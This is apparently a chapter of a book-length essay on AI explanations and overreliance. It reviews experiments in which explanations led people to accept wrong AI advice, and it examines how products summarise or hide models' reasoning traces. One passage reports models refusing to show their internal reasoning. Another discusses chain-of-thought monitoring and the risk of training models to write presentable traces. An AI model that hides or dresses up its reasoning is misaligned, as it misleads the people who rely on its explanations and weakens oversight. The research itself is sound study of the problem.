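A faithful explanation only helps to correct a mistake if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. Suppose Ana's file still includes the loan she has repaid. The software rejects her application, and its explanation faithfully lists her debt payments as the factor that took the most points off her score. The loan officer might check the debts and find the error, or might think 25 percent looks high and confirm the refusal.

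### Counting the mistakes people catch

Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies of what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Take an invented officer who decides 100 applications with the help of software that is right about 80 of them:

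| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice the officer follows | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice the officer rejects | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 |

Explanations raise this officer's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the officer catches fewer of the software's mistakes. If the officer accepted all the software's advice, accuracy would rise to 80 percent, but the officer would catch none of its mistakes. A lender could truthfully report that explanations had improved its decisions, even though the 20 applicants the software got wrong were worse off than before.

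### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it well. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. All of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predicted prices. The model used either two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or all eight, and it either showed its calculation or hid it. The two-input model, about as simple as Ana's formula, added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

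The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Those with a model practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not factor in the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the invented apartment's two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price. Anyone who noticed the odd layout had good reason to give a price well below the model's.

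People who saw the two-input calculation were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. All of them would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. On the invented apartment, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

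The later experiments varied the procedure. Converting the paper's test statistics into standard deviations gives a rough size for the harm in each:

| Experiment | People with a model | What was different | How much closer to the inflated price people stayed if they saw the workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own estimates first | about 0 |
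| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the odd layout | about 0 |

These effects are small to moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group in the first experiment, the one who saw the model's workings would have stayed closer to its price about 55 percent of the time. Among people in the fourth experiment who got no warning, the figure would be about 60 percent.

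The results for the real apartment were less clear. In the first two experiments, seeing the model's workings had no significant effect on how far people departed from its price, but it made their estimates of the actual sale price less accurate. On average, people without a model priced this apartment more accurately than people with one.

### Overload, anchoring or distraction

The third experiment was meant to measure how far people move towards a model's advice. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People with the clear two-input model moved no further than people with the eight-input black box. This time, seeing the model's workings did not stop people from correcting its mistakes.

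Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. One was information overload, since a screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd. The other was anchoring, since people tend to stay close to a figure they already have in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the calculation guessed the inflated prediction accurately, so they had a high figure in mind. Those with a black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone started from their own estimate.

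The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed the guessing step, which was the likely source of anchoring. People who saw the model's workings still did worse, so anchoring could not be the whole explanation. For the odd apartments, half the participants also saw a red "outlier focus" message that asked them to consider the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people departed further from the inflated prices, and those who saw the workings no longer did significantly worse. If the workings had convinced people that the model was right, the message should have made less difference. It helped a lot, which suggests that they had overlooked the layout.

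The researchers had registered the comparisons in the fourth experiment in advance. They later looked for other signs of overload in the first two experiments, and found that people with the clear eight-input model did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and pricing ordinary apartments. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of the message.

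"Overload" may also be too strong a word. The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so the people who did worse had seen only a few extra numbers. Overload should get worse with more inputs, but the researchers had chosen that model because the number of inputs had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes. The experiments also didn't measure attention or mental effort directly. The calculation may instead have distracted people from the apartment. The message also didn't remove the whole difference. In the fourth experiment's second trap, a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, the message reduced the harm from about 0.35 to 0.17 standard deviations. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

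An officer who checks the arithmetic behind Ana's refusal could make the same mistake. The software has applied the formula correctly, so the officer may not think to ask whether the debt figure is out of date.

Interpretable models can still help people find faults. The researchers could design the trap apartments because they could see how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. Someone who examines a model at length before anyone uses it can learn things from its workings that a person pricing twelve apartments in a row may miss.

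### Reasons in plain English

A language model can give reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow than a list of weights but may also be more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people. Each participant judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

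The researchers expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they had explanations, though the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

An unplanned analysis suggests why people didn't become more accurate when explanations led them to follow a fairly accurate system more often. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so people became worse at telling the two apart. With only 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change in accuracy in either direction.

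Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that an AI's explanations made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a written explanation or a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent at first, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

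A sample of 27 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a second experiment with 100 students had a similar result. Students without help solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles, and those with various kinds of AI help solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Students who saw an explanation, a heat map or the AI's estimated probabilities along with its answer did not do significantly better than those who saw the answer alone.

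### Where an explanation did help

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues had a very different outcome. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right about six and wrong about four:

| What students saw | Right answers they followed | Wrong answers they corrected | Accuracy |
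|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI's 60 percent accuracy. Advocates of explanation hope for this pattern, but the students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

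Each group had only 20 students, and the puzzle and logic experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks. Cohen and colleagues therefore can't say why the results differed. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question is a short passage of text, so a student can compare each step of a written explanation with the passage. With a visual puzzle, the student first has to translate the words of the explanation back into shapes.

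### Two opinions from one model

A used-car buyer can check some of an AI's reasons against the photographs, but may not know what the car is worth. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices in 16 car listings were reasonable. The AI model, GPT-5.1, judged 75 percent of the listings correctly. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, two separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the technical details), or both.

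Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations, up from 69.9 percent without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, which was not a significant difference. As with the invented officer, the gain came from agreeing with an AI that was usually right. Even the most accurate group, which saw both explanations and separate verdicts, got only 66.9 percent right, while always following the AI would have got 75 percent right.

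The separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details had a clearer drawback. When they agreed, people who saw them rejected wrong advice only 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for people who didn't. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, so participants may have counted one opinion twice. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

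### Doctors and other experts

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. An expert might be better at spotting a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 US states, in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The clinicians diagnosed patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

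For some patients, the researchers used systematically biased AI models. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about 9 with them. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by more than 4 points.

These explanations should have exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to recognize the problem, but most of the harm remained. The AI models are old by current standards, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help clinicians notice when an explanation reveals bias.

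*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others had one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

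Their own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses, and 80 percent of them were correct, compared with 75 percent of the plain ones. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But they found no significant effect when they included only cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison left out many of the cases where the advice could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question.

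The wrong diagnoses are better evidence of whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Radiologists accepted 30.4 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. They accepted 25.0 percent of the plain wrong diagnoses when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6 percent when it wasn't. These results give no evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists reject more mistakes.

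With the ranked lists, they accepted 63.3 to 80.0 percent of the AI's wrong first choices. Herrewijnen and colleagues had suggested that a model could present the evidence for several diagnoses and leave the doctor to decide. A ranked list may defeat that purpose, because it shows the doctor which diagnosis the AI ranked first.

Saliency maps, which explain an AI's prediction by highlighting parts of a scan, may add little to specialists' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with AI predictions. It reached 88.5 percent when they also saw saliency maps, but this further increase was not significant.

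Explanations can mislead AI experts too. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study of 11 AI professionals at Microsoft, who used charts to examine a model trained on census data. The charts sometimes helped them find missing values, but they often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered the charts to show nonsense. Some made up stories to explain the oddities. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

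### Making mistakes cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people rely on AI too much when the effort of checking its answer outweighs the benefit of getting the answer right, a comparison they usually make without thinking about it. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's explanation of a comprehension question could take about as much effort as answering the question.

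They tested this theory in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first study, some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones too. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving one of those alone takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker.

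In later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, was easier to check than a written list of directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers. How much people rely on AI therefore depends at least partly on their circumstances, which a lender can change.

But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see the error in the explanation itself when the path crosses a wall. "Debt payments too high" doesn't reveal the error, so the officer would have to look for Ana's repaid loan in other records, which might take longer than making the original decision. The LSAT explanations were in between, since students could check the reasoning against the passage but had to judge the logic themselves.

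The theory also helps explain why feature attributions so often fail. They show how the software weighed its inputs, but the officer usually needs to know whether an input is wrong or something important is missing. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people given such explanations often decide no better than people given only the prediction. The meta-analysis is older than most experiments with explanations written by language models, so we can't use it to judge whether the LSAT result is typical.

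### Short explanations can mislead too

If overload were the main problem, shorter explanations would be the solution. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical theory along these lines. They describe a person's sense of control over a decision, A, as a quantity that drifts up or down over time with some random variation:

dA = μ(I) × A × dt + σ × A × dW

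Here I is the amount of information the person receives, σ sets the size of the random variation and dW is the random change itself. The average rate of growth or decline is

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

The last two terms represent mental load, which grows faster as information increases. With invented values of 0.06 for μ₀ and 0.01 for both β and γ, the rate is zero when I is 2. On average, the sense of control grows when I is below 2 and shrinks when I is above 2. If I stayed at 3, the average would fall to about 55 percent of its starting value after ten units of time. According to the theory, people stop engaging with the AI once their sense of control falls below a limit, which is lower for people with more working memory.

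In simulations by Margondai and Mouloua, software that adjusts the amount of information to a person's state does better than software that always gives the most or the least. The paper contains no new data from people. Its equations assume that too much information reduces both people's sense of control and the quality of their decisions, so the simulations can't show that either happens. They propose five predictions for others to test, for example that people will give up on AI help sooner when it shows them more information.

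Overload, or at least distraction, plausibly explains the apartment experiments, where pointing out the odd layout removed much of the harm, but it fits some of the other results poorly. The separate verdicts on used cars were only a word or two each, yet they made people miss more mistakes when the verdicts agreed. Radiologists accepted far more wrong diagnoses with ranked lists than with step-by-step reasoning, although the two were similar in length, averaging 209 and 189 words. The students working on visual puzzles became more confident after reading explanations, which would be surprising if they felt overwhelmed.

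In these cases the explanation may have reassured people instead of overwhelming them. An officer who reads that Ana's debt payments are too high can understand the reason immediately, and it matches the figure in the file. A shorter explanation wouldn't help the officer discover that the figure is wrong.

### Getting people to check

One common remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. This seems to have kept a model from distracting participants in the third apartment experiment, who looked at each apartment first. But 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already used this order, and their results were still mixed. Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In the hotel-review experiment that Buijsman cites, participants kept their original answer in most disagreements with a system that was much more accurate than they were.

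Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that helped. This means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for instance by making them wait for an explanation. In the studies they list, explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect on appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty had none either.

In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose software based on its officers' preferences might therefore reject the version that worked best.

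Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to apply such measures only when people needed them. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and members of the public answered science questions. For each of 30 problems, they decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

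The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when people's trust was low, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which means relying on the AI too much or too little, by up to 38 percent and improved accuracy by up to 20 percent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses didn't help people who trusted the AI too little.

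The result is promising because the measures target both kinds of mistake, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each. A lender would also find the method hard to copy, because the participants learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a loan officer never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Participants also had to report how much they trusted the software, because the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone.

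Another option is to involve people only where the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues used the students' answers from the puzzle experiment to calculate what would have happened if the software had decided the cases in which its top answer was well ahead of the next one, and left the rest to the students. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. But the students would have corrected 31.2 percent of the AI's mistakes instead of 37.5 percent, because nobody would have checked the cases in which the AI was confidently wrong. This may be acceptable for puzzles, but in lending it would leave some applicants with a wrong decision that no person had looked at.

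Warnings about unusual cases, like the message in the apartment experiment, avoid that problem because a person still looks at every case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. But in their experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were odd and why. A second model would miss some unusual cases, and officers might take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

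Ana's file isn't unusual in that sense, since many applicants spend 25 percent of their income on debt. To catch the error in her file, the lender could ask the officer to work out her debt payments from recent bank statements before seeing the score. It could also show the date of the last payment on each loan beside the total. If one of the loans had shown no payments for months, the officer would have a reason to ask Ana about it. Either measure would make the mistake easier to find than any explanation of the formula would, but officers would need enough time to check each file this way.

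## What changes when transparency is a product feature?

A lender that buys its scoring software usually gets the explanations as part of the product. The provider then decides what the loan officer sees, and it has to please its paying customers, who don't include Ana.

### The features on offer

Clicking "Why am I seeing this?" beside an advert or recommended post brings up a few reasons, such as the user's age, location or interests. Source links in a chatbot's answer lead to pages that supposedly support its statements. Reasoning panels show text that looks like the steps the model took to reach its answer.

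Confidence scores estimate how likely a result is to be right. If software gives its results for 100 applicants a confidence score of 80 percent each, and the scores are accurate, about 20 of the results will be wrong, but the officer can't tell from the scores which 20. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability without making their decisions more accurate. It also cites evidence that the confidence language models express in words is often too high, particularly on specialised subjects.

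### Most reasoning panels show a summary

A reasoning trace may omit what determined the answer, and most readers of a reasoning panel don't see the trace itself. The table draws on four developer guides that describe what a product built on each company's models can display: Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

| Models | What the product can display | What the developer gets by default |
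|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later | a summary | no readable reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | a summary | no readable reasoning |
| Gemini 3 | a summary | no readable reasoning |
| DeepSeek V4 | the trace itself | the trace itself |

Vercel, a cloud company, documents the same kind of summary for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treats its gpt-oss models differently because anyone can download and run them. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host the models to return the raw trace by default.

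Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the original model's reasoning, and either the reasoning text or the summary can leave out something important. Several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, may refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still pay for the full reasoning trace.

Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary. From Claude 5 onwards, developers get the summary only if they request it.

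The companies have given several reasons for hiding traces. In 2024, OpenAI listed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", as quoted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison is unhappy with the decision and takes "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the traces. OpenAI's later guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick called a similar change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app.

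The monitoring argument has some merit, because a company that displayed raw traces would be tempted to train its models to write presentable ones, and its safety staff would learn less from those. Protecting a lead over rivals may also be a legitimate business aim, but it doesn't help a loan officer who wants to know why the model recommended refusing Ana.

### The case for building explanations in

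An explanation built into a product reaches people while they are making a decision. A loan officer with a queue of applications is unlikely to open a technical report on the provider's website, but may read a sentence beside the score.

A product can also fit its explanation to the user's work. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of software that recommends a change in a patient's medication. A feature attribution might list age at +0.12, blood pressure at −0.08 and kidney function at +0.15, but the person giving the medicine wants to know why the new dose makes clinical sense. They propose using language models to explain recommendations in the user's professional terms and to answer follow-up questions. They studied six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, which gives better evidence of what such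 users ask for than of whether these explanations would improve their decisions.

Layered designs try to serve several audiences at once by showing a short explanation first and letting readers open more detail if they need it. A loan officer might see one sentence about Ana's debt, click to see the figures behind it, and click again for their sources. An auditor could go further and open the decision record.

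But layers help only the people who open them, and Kilpatrick's remark suggests that few do. The provider also decides where the layers end. In a product built on Claude or GPT-5.5, the last layer an auditor can open is a summary of the reasoning.

Meske and colleagues would sometimes favour an explanation that is plausible in context over full algorithmic detail. This could help a nurse in a hurry, but it also lets a seller offer an explanation that sounds right and has little to do with the system's calculation. They recognise the risk and ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation informs a high-stakes decision.

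### What the seller is paid for

Suppose a provider tests two screens on loan officers. The first gives a short, sensible reason for each recommendation. Officers who use it accept 95 percent of the recommendations, finish early and praise the software. The second lists the records the software hasn't checked. Officers who use it overrule more recommendations, take longer and complain. The first screen will probably sell better, even if only the second would have led someone to find Ana's repaid loan.

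A provider can cause this without intending to mislead anyone, by measuring adoption and satisfaction and keeping whatever raises them. Customers can give higher ratings to designs that help them less, as the experiment on cognitive forcing showed.

A transparency feature can also shift the work of checking onto the user. Once the reasons are on the screen, a provider can say that the officer had the chance to notice the mistake, even if the officer had only two minutes and no access to the original records.

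Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who worked on AI transparency and interviewed seven more for *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study published by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Most of them worked on transparency mainly to debug their models and make them more accurate. One interviewee's managers would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Of the 19 people who answered a question about explanation tools, none fully trusted the results and 12 distrusted them outright.

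The transparency the builders wanted differed from what their organisations supplied. They wanted simple explanations suited to the reader. They ranked dashboards highly for informing professional users, but none of their organisations offered one. They often used model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, but ranked them lowest. For people affected by decisions, their suggestions included audits and a "clear communication channel to appeal AI decisions". When asked what they currently gave those people, only one participant replied, saying that such people generally can't debug a system. Half the participants skipped a question about the right way to deliver transparency to different groups.

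The study is small, and it predates the AI Act, so companies may now feel more legal pressure. But the participants were already working on transparency, and other developers were probably doing less. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky warn that transparency pursued for its own sake can shift accountability to the people affected by a decision. They suggest leaving some information to regulators or other delegates, as car buyers rely on safety authorities instead of testing brakes themselves.

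### When people know more than the AI

A loan officer may have information that the software lacks, such as that Ana has just changed jobs. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people use such knowledge.

Researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge 40 candidates each. For the first 20, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the rest, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which a manager would learn by meeting the candidate. This rating carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The AI never had it, and the researchers told participants so.

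Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others watched reasoning appear word by word, either as one paragraph or as a longer version with three lines of argument. The original reasoning came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and was too long to read in the time available, so the researchers had a model shorten it into text that sounded like someone working out the answer. Commercial reasoning summaries also condense the original.

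| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when people knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Brief and long reasoning had about the same effect on agreement, so shortening the panel wouldn't have prevented the increase. When everyone had the same facts, agreeing more was sensible, because the researchers had designed the task so the AI would do better than people. Accuracy rose modestly. With the personality rating, people could do better than the AI, but those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about 4 percentage points more often than those who didn't.

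The extra knowledge improved accuracy in every group, but less in the groups that saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what participants knew. The accuracy figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because reasoning had already raised accuracy a little in the first half, which left less room for a gain in the second. A first-half advantage of 3.2 points would account for the whole difference in gains between the long-reasoning group and the group without reasoning. The rise in agreement is firmer evidence, since people deferred more to an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact.

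Deciding first didn't prevent the effect, although it seems to have protected people in one of the apartment-price experiments. But the hiring task was artificial, and experienced recruiters might rely more on their own impressions.

### An AI that is right half the time

Palod and colleagues looked at people who can't easily check an answer for themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25:

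| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers about as often. They also judged answers correctly as often as the two-sided group did.

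In the study, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group without an explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent in the group shown the trace and 40.9 percent in the group shown arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of 7 percentage points. The two-sided format is promising, but the experiment is too small to establish that it works.

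Participants also reported whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 percent of the traces. Yet DeepSeek R1 had produced both the answers and the traces, while another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. A company that chose its explanations by user rating would have picked the format with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

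### Confident wording

Sellers also influence the tone of an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. The researchers planted mistakes in most of the reasoning and varied the wording from hesitant ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

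Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3 percent where it contained invented details, but only 39.4 percent where it left out an important step. Some of these reports were probably guesses, because 15.5 percent of people who saw sound reasoning also reported an error.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, by about enough to lower a reporting rate of 50 percent to 38 percent. It had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI, so a company that surveyed its users about trust would miss the effect. Participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Few products include such a question, so people may overlook even more errors in ordinary use.

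Omissions are the hardest of these faults to see, and a summary omits things by design. An officer who reads three sensible sentences about Ana's finances can't see what the summary left out.

### Source links

A source link gives the reader something outside the model to check. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 online workers to compare pairs of answers in which one answer was better supported or more complete than the other. The workers first chose the answer they trusted more, then compared the same pair again with one of three kinds of extra information: a list of sources, links from individual statements to sources, or a note on whether the answer covered the topic broadly.

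Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it. Links for individual statements led the most people to switch from the worse answer to the better one. Even with the information, workers didn't prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion, and others chose answers that were clearer or more practical.

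Commercial source links are unlikely to do as well. In the experiment, the extra information was always truthful, and the worse answers in the source tests came with a statement that they had no traceable origin. A seller has little reason to attach such a statement to its own product's answers. Łajewska and Balog also note that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations, so a reader has to open the link to check whether it supports the claim. Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the sample is narrower than the total suggests.

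### Facebook's ad explanations

An older case shows how hard it can be for users to discover that an explanation is incomplete. In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues published *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, an audit of Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then bought adverts aimed at these volunteers, so they knew the true targeting criteria and could compare them with the ones Facebook gave.

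The researchers found the explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. An explanation gave at most one of the specific attributes an advertiser had selected, and tended to favour a common one. It could also mention characteristics the advertiser had never specified. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both debt relief and music, the explanation might mention only music, and a user would have no reason to suspect anything else. The researchers warned that advertisers could hide sensitive or discriminatory targeting by adding a common attribute.

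In 2019 Facebook changed the feature to list more of the interests and categories that had matched a user with an advert. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, added information about how people's activity feeds the machine-learning models that help decide which adverts they see. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to tell users the main parameters used to target an advert at them and, where applicable, how to change those parameters.

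The audit therefore can't be used to judge today's explanations, but they are still hard to check. An advertiser's criteria only determine who could see an advert, and Meta's models then select among those people. A list of topics doesn't show how much each topic counted, and users can't test the list unless they can run an experiment like Andreou's.

### What the reader can do next

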